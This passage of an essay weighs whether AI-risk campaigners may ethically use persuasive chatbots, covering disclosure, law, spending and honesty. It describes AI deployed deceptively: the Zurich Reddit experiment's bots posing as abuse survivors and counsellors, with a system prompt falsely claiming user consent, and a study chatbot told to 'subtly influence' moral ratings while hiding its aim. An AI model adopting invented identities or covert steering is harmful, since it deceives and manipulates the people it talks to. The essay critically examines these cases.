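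A chatbot can also produce factual claims faster than anyone can check them. *AI is getting dangerously good at political persuasion*, a 2025 opinion piece in The Star, calls this "Gish-galloping AI", after a debating tactic in which a speaker makes so many claims that the opponent can't answer them all. In the experiments that compared AI with human persuaders, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. A visitor who spent a minute on each would need over half an hour to check them. Each claim may be a genuine reason, so the chatbot isn't bypassing her reasoning. But she may take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, when a model can produce a long list for almost any position. An operator who knowingly encourages this mistake is relying on it to persuade her.

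Feigned curiosity is harder to judge. A good teacher asks what a student thinks before explaining, and a chatbot that asks can respond to the visitor's doubts. But the chatbot misleads the visitor if it says it is "really curious" and has an open mind when its prompt fixes the conclusion. She then thinks they are working out the answer together, and she may be less wary or disclose things she would never tell a campaigner.

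Fear is a reasonable response to a serious danger, so a message isn't manipulative just because it is frightening. It becomes trickery when it causes more fear than the operator's own evidence supports, for instance if a chatbot never mentions how uncertain the forecasts are. It becomes pressure if the chatbot tells a father who wants to end the conversation that he is abandoning his daughter.

The hardest case is a chatbot that uses only true facts but selects them all from one side. McKenna (2025), in *Sophistry on steroids?*, uses a definition of rational persuasion from the philosophers Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas. Under this definition, the persuader must change someone's attitude only by giving them reasons, the person must change it because they recognise some of those reasons, and the persuader must intend all of this. McKenna assumes that AI systems have no intentions, and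 so applies the definition to whoever deploys the chatbot. An operator whose chatbot gives twenty sound reasons for one side and none for the other still meets the definition.

A campaign can persuade people with rational arguments and still leave them badly informed, because it presents only one side. Barristers also argue one side, but the jury knows whom each barrister represents and hears them both. A visitor who doesn't know that the chatbot is an advocate has no reason to look for opposing arguments.

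### The covert experiment on Reddit

In April 2025 the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, told its users that researchers from the University of Zurich had been experimenting on them. Users of the forum post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to comments that change their view. The researchers' accounts posted 1,783 AI-written comments over four months, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The forum bans undisclosed AI, and the researchers had not asked its users or moderators for permission.

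*Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, the CMV Mod Team's 2025 announcement, lists some of the identities that the accounts assumed. One claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape and described the woman who had targeted him when he was 15. Others posed as a trauma counsellor, a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. The researchers also had a second model guess users' gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their posting histories, so that the first could tailor its arguments. The university's ethics commission had approved arguments based on people's values, but the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it again.

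The researchers also misled the AI. According to The Decoder, they wrote in the system prompt that the users had "provided informed consent" and told the model not to worry about ethics or privacy. Presumably they expected it to object otherwise.

The researchers defended r/changemyview as an ethical setting because its users ask for counterarguments. They said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that they had read every comment to make sure it was harmless. They admitted breaking the forum's rules and apologised, but thought the subject important enough to justify breaking them. Their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), begins with the danger that malicious actors will use AI to manipulate public opinion. It reports that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones. A delta shows that someone publicly credited an argument, which is stronger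 evidence than a survey answer, but nobody checked whether those people still held the new view a month later.

Users objected most to the deception. They had agreed to let other people challenge their opinions, but not to be the subjects of an experiment by a machine that invented a personal history. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried that people who suspect they are arguing with bots may stop taking part in the forum in good faith. The moderators said that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, which required no deception.

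A commenter on Retraction Watch's report asked why it mattered who wrote the words, since the words had the effect. It matters when someone writes that he survived abuse and holds a surprising opinion about it, because his experience is part of the evidence, and here it was invented. It might not matter for a mathematical proof. Another commenter, answering the claim that asking for consent would have ruined the study, said the researchers could have asked the forum whether it would accept some deceptive posts for research, without saying which ones. The users would probably have refused, but the commenter pointed out that this is no excuse for not asking. The moderators say they would have declined.

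The university objected less strongly than the users did. Its ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter review, including coordination with communities beforehand. Retraction Watch also learned that the researchers had not followed recommendations from the commission. Yet the university considered the risks minimal and the insights important, and thought suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Reddit made formal legal demands, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers then decided not to publish, and the university told Research Live they did so "of their own accord" (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*).

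An AI-risk campaign could easily run accounts that pose as worried former engineers. Even if every statement about AI in their posts were accurate, the campaign would still have deceived everyone who trusted the engineers' supposed experience.

### A chatbot that concealed its direction

The people in a smaller study from Hong Kong knew they were talking to a chatbot and had consented to research, but they didn't know the chatbot was meant to change their views. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people, mostly students, to rate how immoral eight acts were on a scale of 1 to 9. In one, a manager promotes a relative who performs poorly. After each of four ratings, participants spent five minutes discussing the act with a chatbot. After each of the other four, they chatted about something neutral, such as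 whether they preferred cats or dogs.

The chatbot shifted average ratings in both directions. It argued for leniency if someone rated an act above 5 and for a stricter view if the rating was below 5. Among the 26 people in the main analysis who had both kinds of conversation, strict arguments raised the average from 3.2 to 4.4, and it was 4.7 two weeks later. Across all 47 people who returned, lenient arguments lowered the average from 7.5 to 7.0, and it later fell to 6.8.

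Participants found the persuasive chatbot and the neutral one equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues conclude from this that they were unaware of the influence. This is weak evidence, because people can like someone they know is trying to change their minds, and it isn't obvious what "convincing" means in a chat about cats. Asking participants afterwards what they thought the chatbot was trying to do would have been a better test. The claim that the effect lasted also needs some caution, because the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and high ratings in the neutral condition drifted down over the two weeks without any persuasion.

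The instructions describe the chatbot as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" whose goal is to "subtly influence" the rating, and forbid it to reveal which way. Otherwise they read like advice for a considerate conversation, telling the chatbot to ask for the person's reasons, restate them fairly, avoid accusations and admit uncertainty. Someone who read only the transcripts might find nothing wrong with them. An operator can therefore manipulate people with a polite, accurate chatbot if its politeness helps to hide its purpose.

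### What a warning costs

The obvious remedy is to warn people. Reed Orchinik and David Rand tested this in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, a September 2026 paper that has not yet passed peer review. Some of their 3,208 American participants read a short warning before talking to a persuasive chatbot. The warning was that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to "persuade or manipulate", and that they may emphasise one side.

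The warning cut the change in attitudes by 48%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Without it, people moved an average of 8.4 points toward the chatbot's position, though this varied widely by topic. The warning had no clear effect on people's overall trust in generative AI.

In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would take. The general warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points, and the version that named the side reduced it by 3.5. A difference of a couple of points between the two warnings could have gone undetected, but naming the side evidently didn't eliminate whatever persuasive effect remained after the general warning.

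An operator who owes visitors a disclosure therefore has a financial reason not to make it. In the earlier example of a $10,000 campaign, halving the eight-point shift would raise the cost of 100 lasting points from $62.50 to $125. Saving that money is a poor excuse for staying silent, because half the effect would then depend on people not knowing they are talking to an advocate. Whether high stakes could excuse silence is a separate question.

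This argument is incomplete, because a warning can also make people too suspicious. A visitor who dismisses a sound argument about AI because she has read the word "manipulate" is no better informed. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether their participants became better at telling good arguments from bad ones or just resisted both. They studied political issues with reasonable arguments on both sides, and note that the result may differ for factual beliefs.

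But an operator doesn't have to use the experiment's wording. She owes visitors the facts that would affect how they read the chatbot's messages, such as who built it and what it argues for. If she has taken care that it won't manipulate them, she doesn't need to suggest that it will. Nobody has measured how this plainer notice alone affects persuasion, because everyone in the experiment who was told which side the chatbot was on had also read the general warning.

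### Chatbots that correct people's beliefs

Some people object even to open attempts at persuasion. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) draw on their analysis of conversations from Costello and colleagues' first study, in which a chatbot argued people out of conspiracy theories. They were interested in the people it failed to persuade. Some were indifferent, but others were furious, and one of them wrote, "I'm sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses."

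Wardle and colleagues worry that such people may leave with stronger beliefs and perhaps a lasting distrust of chatbots. They give quotations rather than a count, and acknowledge that researchers dispute how often corrections backfire. Even when belief falls on average, a minority can end up worse off, and a campaign that looks only at averages will miss them.

They also point out that the researchers wrote only one paragraph of instructions for 1.4 million words of conversation. The chatbot often used techniques from motivational interviewing, such as affirming what people said and reflecting it back to them, though the prompt never mentioned these. So an operator who forbids the tactics she can think of may still get others, and she has to read transcripts to find out.

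Reading the conversations creates a further problem, because people disclose their health, politics and fears in them. Removing names may not prevent others from recognising these people. Wardle and colleagues note that Costello and colleagues redacted personal details before publishing their transcripts, but that this isn't standard practice. Campaigns have fewer safeguards than universities. Samin, for example, quoted titotal's conversations in public. Visitors may well speak less freely if they know they could be quoted, which is a reason to tell them beforehand.

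Wardle and colleagues want an independent board to advise on whether researchers should try to persuade people on a given topic at all. Conspiracy theories are an easy case because most of them are false. A board on AI risk would have to decide whether to approve persuading people of one side of an unresolved dispute. It might reasonably allow this only if the other side could do the same.

A good defense of chatbots is that, unlike advertisements, they can answer questions. A patient, well-informed chatbot can address someone's particular reason for doubting, explain a term repeatedly without embarrassing them, and provide a source when asked. McKenna sees nothing irrational in changing your mind after such a conversation, if you have thought about the arguments. A knowledgeable and trustworthy friend would be better, but few people have one for every subject.

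People recognise an advertisement and discount it, but they may not discount a persuasive chatbot, because it looks like the assistants they use for recipes and tax forms. The chatbot can also keep arguing indefinitely, so a visitor who wants the argument to end has to end it herself. Using a chatbot is more respectful than advertising only if the visitor knows it is an advocate, can leave easily, and gets a clear concession when she makes a good point.

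### Who supplies the arguments

A chatbot could treat every visitor well and still harm public debate. McKenna argues that the main danger of persuasive AI is that a few powerful actors may come to dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments people draw on when they discuss public questions.

The argument starts from the fact that most disputed questions have good arguments on several sides. Nobody can think of them all, so we depend on universities, the press, think tanks and one another to supply them. This works well if the arguments in circulation are a fair sample of those that exist. Until now, producing and spreading arguments took time and labour, which limited how much anyone could contribute. AI removes that limit, but only a handful of companies can build the leading models, so those companies could decide which arguments most people hear. McKenna thinks this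 would be a problem even if the companies meant well, because they could be wrong about which arguments are good.

The weakest step is the claim that whoever builds the models controls the arguments. As The Star notes, a campaign adviser can adapt an existing model and put it on a website or WhatsApp, so small groups can enter this market, as Samin's did. But they still need an audience, and a company that spends $100 million on advertising can buy far more conversations than a non-profit with $10,000.

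An AI-risk campaigner could use this as an excuse to build chatbots of her own, arguing that her side needs them if the industry is going to flood the market. She may be right, but then both sides would be flooding the market, and someone who talks to only one side's chatbot would still get a poor sample of the arguments. She could do more about that problem by having her chatbot link to its best critics.

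### What the law and suppliers require

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied to chatbots since 2 August 2026. Providers must design their chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. A campaign that launches a chatbot in the EU under its own name probably counts as a provider.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A chatbot that frightens someone into signing a petition probably falls outside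 the ban, because signing does them little harm, but one that frightens a vulnerable teenager into leaving school might be covered.

California's bot law, in force since July 2019, is narrower. It prohibits using a bot online to mislead people in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of the communication and so sell them something or influence their vote in an election. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law doesn't cover a bot that only tries to change someone's opinion of AI risk, but it could cover one that urges them to vote for a candidate who favours a pause.

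None of these provisions requires an operator to say what the chatbot is meant to persuade people to believe. Other laws, such as those on data protection and political advertising, may add duties.

Suppliers' terms can be stricter than the law. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibit using its services for political campaigning or lobbying. A chatbot that asks visitors to write to a legislator about a bill could well break that rule. Anthropic relaxed its general ban on campaign and lobbying content in September 2025, but still prohibits deceptive uses and the targeting of voters. Companies revise these terms, so an operator should check the current version and ask the supplier in writing whether the project is allowed.

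### When the model's maker has a stake

The companies that set these terms also have a financial stake in AI regulation. A company gains if its model persuades people to oppose rules that would cost it money. It can also gain from some rules, since a large firm can afford expensive safety tests more easily than a small rival can. A model's arguments for regulation therefore don't necessarily hurt its maker, and viewers of the Sanders video had less reason to treat Claude's answers as a confession than the promotion suggested.

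An AI company can influence the argument through training, without changing the operator's prompt. Training like OpenAI's, which made GPT-5.2 resist instructions to promote conspiracy theories, could also make a model argue weakly for a law its maker dislikes. This could happen unintentionally if the people who rate the model's answers share the company's outlook. None of the experiments described so far shows that any company's training has had this effect on arguments about regulation, but an operator who uses only one model would find it hard to notice.

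She can look for it by giving the same prompt to models from several companies with different interests, including a model whose weights are freely available. Graders can then score the replies without knowing which model wrote them. If one model keeps leaving out the case for strict liability, she should use another. Whatever she finds, she should tell visitors which company made the model and that the company has an interest in the subject.

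### What a permissible tool would disclose and do

McKenna argues that if a chatbot is acceptable only when its claims are true and its makers mean well, people who disagree about the subject will also disagree about whether the chatbot is acceptable. Someone who doubts a vaccine will object to a chatbot that promotes it, however careful the chatbot's makers were. The conditions for an AI-risk chatbot therefore need to be ones that someone who thinks the danger is entirely imaginary could still check.

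One is a notice that visitors see before the first message. It might read:

> This is an AI chatbot. Our charity wants stricter laws on AI and set it up to argue that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Experts disagree about this. The chatbot will mostly give you one side, and it can make mistakes. Our staff can read your conversation, and we delete it after 30 days. The AI company whose model we use has a financial interest in these laws.

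Links to the full prompt, the latest audit and a strong critic of the charity's position would appear below it. Samin keeps his prompt private, so visitors and critics cannot see what he asked for.

The chatbot should start without asking for personal details. If a visitor mentions her job, the chatbot can use that to choose an example, and it should explain the choice if she asks. It should make two or three claims at a time, with sources, and wait for her response. It shouldn't claim to be curious, worried or undecided. If she asks for the best argument against its position, it should give one that a critic would recognise, and it should admit when it can't answer a point she makes.

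The operator should also keep persuasion separate from requests for action. If the chatbot asks for a signature just after describing a catastrophe, people have to decide when they are least inclined to think. A link that stays on the page lets them sign the next day. If someone says the conversation has left them distressed or unable to sleep, the chatbot should stop arguing and suggest that they talk to someone they trust or to a professional.

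Someone who doesn't share the operator's view of AI should read a sample of conversations every month, with personal details removed, and publish what they find. They should look especially at conversations with visitors who left angry or agreed very quickly.

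## Whether using persuasive AI undermines the warning

Even if a campaigner tells visitors what her chatbot is for and keeps its claims accurate, a critic may say she should never have built it, because using AI to warn about AI discredits the warning. This self-undermining objection usually combines several complaints: that she contradicts herself, makes people distrust advocates who never used AI, joins a contest that richer opponents will win, and lets the size of the danger excuse anything. She can answer only some of these complaints by changing the tool.

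### Building what one warns against

Suppose the campaigner tells a newspaper that AI can now change minds on a huge scale and that society isn't ready for it, then launches a chatbot to change minds a month later. She can still be right, just as a smoker can be right about the dangers of cigarettes. But people who can't judge the technical arguments will look at her conduct, and may conclude that she doesn't think persuasive AI is very dangerous, or thinks it is dangerous only when other people use it. She also adds a little to the danger by training her staff in automated persuasion and getting visitors used to it.

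The campaigner might reply that today's chatbots aren't the systems people fear. Many people who expect a catastrophe are thinking of an AI far more capable than any human, with goals of its own, that might persuade a company's executives to trust it or recruit people to act for it. An advocacy chatbot argues for what its operator wrote in the prompt and stops when the operator switches it off. If the campaigner has warned only about superhuman systems that escape control, she can use such a chatbot without contradicting herself, just as an opponent of nuclear weapons can work with X-rays.

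Anyone who has warned about persuasion tools in human hands, as Kokotajlo and Barnes did, can't give this reply, because an AI-risk chatbot is one of those tools. The campaigner also can't say that current AI persuades too weakly to matter, since it has already out-persuaded world-champion debaters. She has to explain which uses she objects to and show that hers is different. A doctor who campaigns against careless opioid prescriptions can still give a patient morphine after surgery, because she objects to the carelessness and not to every use of opioids. But if the campaigner says that persuasive AI is acceptable when it is accurate and open about its purpose, she must also accept an AI company's chatbot that meets those conditions.

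Another possible reply is that if a nine-minute conversation with a chatbot can move sceptics by 15 points, that is itself a reason to worry about AI. But visitors who leave convinced that AI may kill everyone learn nothing about persuasive AI unless the operator tells them what she instructed the chatbot to do and how far their opinions moved. Senator Blumenthal's cloned voice worked as a demonstration because he told the hearing about it immediately.

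Someone who uses persuasive AI to warn about AI risk could wait until afterwards to reveal it. The Zurich experiment showed many people what AI can do on a forum, but only after the forum's users had spent months arguing with AI accounts, including some that posed as trauma counsellors. Telling people later can make the deception useful as a demonstration, but by then they have lost the chance to refuse to take part.

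Revealing the method also weakens the message. Suppose the organiser shows her audience that the same model could have moved them just as far in the opposite direction. They now have good evidence that AI is persuasive, but less reason to trust their new worry about extinction. She would do better to demonstrate persuasion on another subject, such as rent control. Half the audience could talk to a chatbot that favours it and half to one that opposes it, and she could then show everyone both sets of results and both prompts. This would support her claim that AI can change minds, but she would still have to argue separately that it could cause human extinction.

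A campaigner who uses persuasive AI to warn about AI risk is inconsistent if she has condemned all persuasive AI or hides her own use of it, but not if she has said which uses are wrong and avoids them.

### When listeners suspect a machine

When AI-risk groups use chatbots to write letters, people who write their own can lose credibility too. Suppose a professor writes to her senator about AI risk in her own words, and an aide files her letter with the form mail because he has read that these groups use chatbots. Losing credibility this way would hurt campaigns about AI risk more than most, because few people can check the arguments and many have to rely on who is making them.

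Knowing that an AI wrote an argument doesn't seem to make it much less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy such as paying college athletes. Participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, that a human policy expert had written it, or nothing about who wrote it. The messages shifted support by 9.7 points on average. The shift was one point smaller with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that could be due to chance, and almost the same as with no label. Older people reacted worse to the AI label, by about three points.

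People think less of an author who discloses using AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments, with more than 3,000 participants in total, in which people who disclosed that they had used AI were trusted less because others saw their use of it as less legitimate. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that labels made content seem less accurate but otherwise had limited effects. A reader can evidently accept an argument and still trust the person who sent it less, which matters to a campaign that hopes people will still believe it next year.

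These experiments didn't test how people react when they discover that an author hid the use of AI. Gallegos and colleagues told participants about the AI before they read the message, and chose policies on which few Americans had strong opinions. The problem the professor describes arises when a journalist discovers that a campaign secretly used AI.

Secret use can work until then. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 2,939 people write paragraphs about politics with and without AI. Readers who didn't know which paragraphs were AI-assisted thought the writers who used AI were better informed, more confident and more extreme, and were much more likely to think them well educated. Writers changed the AI's draft in only 23% of cases, and a warning that AI might make their opinions seem more extreme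 did not make them edit more. In further tests, readers trusted AI-assisted writers more, and found their writing more persuasive, when the AI had done more to distort how the writers came across.

If a campaign gives supporters an AI tool that drafts letters to Congress, the letters will probably seem more confident and better informed than the people who send them. A legislator who learns that AI drafted the letters will have good reason to feel misled, even if every sender agreed with every word. Röttger and colleagues found that AI made different writers seem more alike, so the legislator may find out sooner than the campaign expects.

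There is less evidence that suspicion spreads to people who don't use AI. In *PeerPen* (2026), a study of AI writing help for online mental health support, interviewees expected that once such a tool became known, readers would doubt every comment, including those written without it, an effect the study calls "authorship spillover". This is a prediction by a few people about messages whose main value is that somebody cares, and it may not apply to letters about legislation. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* describes a "Replicant Effect", in which readers distrust AI-written text mainly when they know that some of what they are reading is by humans and some is not, as is now the case with mail to senators.

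Opponents can also attack a chatbot as partisan. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, 2,144 Americans who held a common economic misconception discussed it with ChatGPT, which had instructions to correct them truthfully. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party, and saw its maker's chief executive with a politician from the other side. This reduced the change in their opinions by 28%. They argued back more, and 22% reversed their view, compared with 34% of people who got no warning. A general caveat that AI can be biased had no measurable effect.

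So if a rival convinces conservatives that an AI-risk chatbot is a liberal project, the chatbot will probably persuade fewer of them, but still some. The attack on ChatGPT also slightly reduced people's trust in AI chatbots in general. We don't know whether an attack on one AI-risk group would reduce trust in the scientists who agree with it.

A fairly inexpensive experiment could test whether one group's use of persuasive AI lowers trust in other advocates. Participants would all read the same article about AI risk by a human scientist. Beforehand, a third would read a news report that an unrelated AI-risk group had run an openly labelled chatbot, a third would read that the group had run secret accounts, and a third would read a report about something else. If only the report about secret accounts lowered trust in the scientist, openness would protect other advocates. If both reports did,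 even an openly labelled chatbot would reduce trust in advocates who had no part in running it.

Human authorship is becoming a selling point. James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas, ended his advertisements in 2026 with the words "Made by humans, not A.I.", according to IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026). A group that warns about AI could make the same claim more naturally than almost anyone, but it could no longer do so if it launched a chatbot.

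On the present evidence, the risk of losing credibility is a strong argument against using secret accounts, ghostwritten testimony and invented sources, but a weak one against using a chatbot that discloses it is an AI.

### A contest that money decides

If automated advocacy becomes normal, it may favour whoever can pay for the most of it. A campaigner who expects the AI industry to have more money should therefore defend a norm against this kind of persuasion, which is harder to do if she uses it herself. This objection applies even to a chatbot that is accurate and open about its purpose.

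AIGSI and AISGF, the groups behind Samin's chatbot, write on their fundraising page that "when both sides have a chance to present their arguments, our side wins". A commenter on Samin's announcement was less confident, writing that if debate-bots are going to compete for public opinion, it was hard to see how AI safety advocates could win against people with many billions of dollars to spend.

A simple model shows what each of them is assuming. Suppose a side's influence is proportional to its spending multiplied by its effectiveness, meaning how much opinion each dollar moves. If the safety side spends *m* with effectiveness *e*, and the industry spends *M* with effectiveness *E*, the safety side's share of the influence is

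*me* / (*me* + *ME*)

If the industry spends ten times as much as the safety side and both are equally effective per dollar, the safety side has about 9% of the influence.

| Safety side's effectiveness per dollar, compared with the industry's | Its share when outspent ten to one |
|---|---|
| The same | 9% |
| Twice | 17% |
| 2.4 times | 19% |
| Five times | 33% |
| Ten times | 50% |

Samin's side can win from this position only if having better arguments makes it more than ten times as effective. When Costello and colleagues limited a model to accurate statements, it was 2.4 times as effective at refuting conspiracy theories as at promoting them. That advantage disappears if the other side is free to lie, and it would probably be smaller on a disputed question such as AI risk.

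### Who gains if everyone automates

In this model, if chatbots make both sides' money more effective by the same factor, the shares don't change unless the poorer side relies on volunteers. Suppose the safety side has $1 million and volunteers whose work is worth another $4 million, while the industry has $10 million and no volunteers. Suppose also that chatbots make each dollar five times as effective, but not the volunteers' work.

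| Who uses chatbots | Safety side's share of the influence |
|---|---|
| Neither side | 33% |
| Only the safety side | 47% |
| Both sides | 15% |
| Only the industry | 9% |

The safety side gets a larger share by using chatbots, whether or not the industry uses them. But if both sides use them rather than neither, the safety side's share falls from 33% to 15% and the industry's rises from 67% to 85%. The industry therefore has no reason to agree that both sides should stop, and only a law or a rule imposed by the platforms could bring the safety side back to 33%.

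The campaigner therefore has to ask whether the industry would hold back if she did. If it would, using her chatbot starts a race that cuts her side's share by more than half. If it wouldn't, holding back loses her side six points and achieves nothing.

Political campaigns already use AI in their advertising, so AI-risk groups would not be the first to use it for persuasion. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks election advertising, counted $137 million of spending on advertisements made at least partly with AI during the 2026 US midterm campaign, according to IBTimes UK. It had found less than $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle. These advertisements were mostly not about AI policy, and a generated video is different from a chatbot, but they make it hard to believe that one small charity's chatbot would tempt a technology company to automate its lobbying. A chatbot built by a large and respected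 safety organisation would be a more influential example.

### What the two sides spend

The ten-to-one ratio was only an example. In the 2026 midterms, the two sides spent similar amounts through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose donors include Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, wants light national regulation, while Public First wants stricter safeguards.

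After the election, NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported that Leading the Future had spent $54 million or more and that Public First had, by its own count, spent over $63 million. Earlier counts differ. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* cites CNBC's figures from filings up to 20 October, and its *Independent groups spent $3.1 billion on US congressional elections* (2026) cites a count from Anadolu Agency.

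| Count | For lighter regulation | For stricter regulation | Stricter side's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| UA.News, from CNBC | $34 million | $39 million | 53% |
| UA.News, from Anadolu | $36 million | $25.6 million | 42% |
| NDTV Profit, after the election | $54 million | $63 million | 54% |

These counts leave out much of the industry's money. Super PACs funded by Meta were prepared to spend $65 million (Arizona Capitol Times, 2026). Adding all of that to Leading the Future's total lowers the stricter side's share to 35%. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, report that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in total, mainly to Republicans, and that Brockman and his wife gave $50 million. If we count those gifts instead of Leading the Future's spending, and add Meta's money, the industry's total is $231 million and the stricter side's share is 21%. Even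 this count, which is certainly too broad because people give to parties for many reasons, puts the industry's advantage at less than four to one.

However, a campaigner who wants companies to stop building advanced AI can't count Public First's money as support for her cause. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. Anthropic also gave millions to a related non-profit, on condition that none of it went to elections. NDTV Profit calls both networks "unabashed promoters of AI". Leading the Future alone outspends a charity with a budget of $10,000 by more than 5,000 to one.

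### Why spending isn't influence

The most expensive fight of the cycle was a Democratic primary for Congress. Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who helped write New York's AI safety law, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Under the simple model, his side had 65% of the influence, but he lost by four points. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

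The industry lost expensive races too. Super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. In an NBC exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Sledge found that shortly before the election, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. People who follow campaign finance told him the industry had realised how unpopular it was.

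This somewhat supports AIGSI and AISGF's confidence, but less than it may seem to. Someone who votes against a data centre may be thinking about her electricity bill, and advertisements don't give either side a fair hearing. If the public already leans towards regulation, the safety side also needs a chatbot less and has more to lose from a race in which money matters more.

Public support is also not enough to pass a law. As NDTV Profit points out, a federal bill has to get through both houses of Congress and avoid a presidential veto, so blocking one is much easier than passing one. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. The industry can block these by keeping 41 senators unconvinced, so a safety campaign with half of the influence could still fail to get any law passed.

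Escalation is therefore a real argument against all mass persuasion by AI, including honest chatbots. Its strength depends on the campaign's size and on whether others would copy it. A campaigner who builds a chatbot anyway can at least support laws that would restrict hers as much as the industry's.

### Does believing in extinction excuse anything?

Someone who says AI will probably kill everyone but won't use the most persuasive tool available can look as if she doesn't believe it. But if she is willing to use anything, including lies, she starts to reason like the AI developers and AI systems she warns about. Some developers say they must build dangerous systems because less careful rivals would otherwise build them first, and the AI that Yudkowsky and Soares fear would deceive people whenever that served its goals.

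Refusing to use one method doesn't show that a campaigner doubts the danger, just as refusing to falsify a trial doesn't show that a cancer researcher doubts cancer is deadly. A campaigner who uses an accurate, clearly labelled chatbot is also still acting on the concern. Whether the danger could justify going further is a harder question.

**The emergency argument.** Suppose a man is trying to get his neighbour out of a burning house. The neighbour won't leave without his wife, so the man says she is already outside, though he has no idea where she is. Most people would forgive this lie if it saved the neighbour's life. Human extinction would be far worse than one death, so a campaigner might think she has a much better excuse for lying.

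But the lie in the burning house is excusable because the man can see the fire, the lie will probably work, there is no time to explain, and the neighbour will soon see that the danger was real. The number of lives at stake has little to do with it. A campaigner who deceives visitors about AI has none of these excuses. Researchers dispute how great the danger is, one more conversation will almost certainly not decide the outcome, she has months or years to explain, and her visitors may never find out whether she was right.

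Lying also seems to help very little. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make things up, it was no more persuasive. Hiding the chatbot's purpose is more tempting, because the warning that Orchinik and Rand tested cut the chatbot's effect by about half. In the earlier example, the chatbot shifts opinion by eight points and 40% of that shift lasts a month, so secrecy would add four points at first and 1.6 after a month. That is a small gain for misleading every visitor, even to someone who is sure that extinction is coming.

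Some people think a campaigner must not do certain things, however much good she expects from them. One reason is that people are most tempted to deceive when they think the stakes are high, so a rule against deception is of little use if it allows exceptions in those cases. People who expect enormous benefits from AI could also cite high stakes to justify lying about how safe it is.

Campaigners ask that AI systems not deceive people, even when a system has calculated that deception would be for the best, because the system may be wrong and people would have no chance to correct it. A campaigner whose chatbot talks to 10,000 people may be wrong too, and if she deceives them, they can't correct her either.

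An absolute limit is hard to defend, though. If one lie were certain to prevent human extinction, most people would think it was right to lie. Some philosophers therefore accept limits that hold except when keeping them would be disastrous. But this exception depends on what the particular lie would prevent, not on how bad extinction would be. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 90% may still have no reason to think that deceiving the visitors to her website would lower that chance rather than raise it.

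Even a campaigner who cares only about results has a reason to be honest if she needs people to believe her later, for example when a particular AI system turns out to be dangerous. Suppose an honest campaign persuades 1,000 people a year. A deceptive one persuades 1,500, but each year there is a 15% chance that someone exposes it, after which it persuades nobody.

| Length of the campaign | Honest | Deceptive, on average |
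|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3,000 | 3,859 |
| 6 years | 6,000 | 6,229 |
| 7 years | 7,000 | 6,794 |
| 10 years | 10,000 | 8,031 |

Honesty does better than deception from the seventh year on, but some people who worry about AI think there are only a few years left to act. On these figures, they would do better to deceive. The argument also gives a campaigner who is confident they will never be caught no reason to be honest.

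The figures change if we include the harm to other advocates. If exposure also causes honest groups to persuade 3,000 fewer people, the deceptive campaign's average over three years falls to about 2,700, which is worse than being honest. A campaigner who considers only her own results will miss this. With different invented numbers, deception could still persuade more people overall, so someone who wants a firm reason not to deceive also needs the argument from fixed limits.

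### Wei Dai's possible exception

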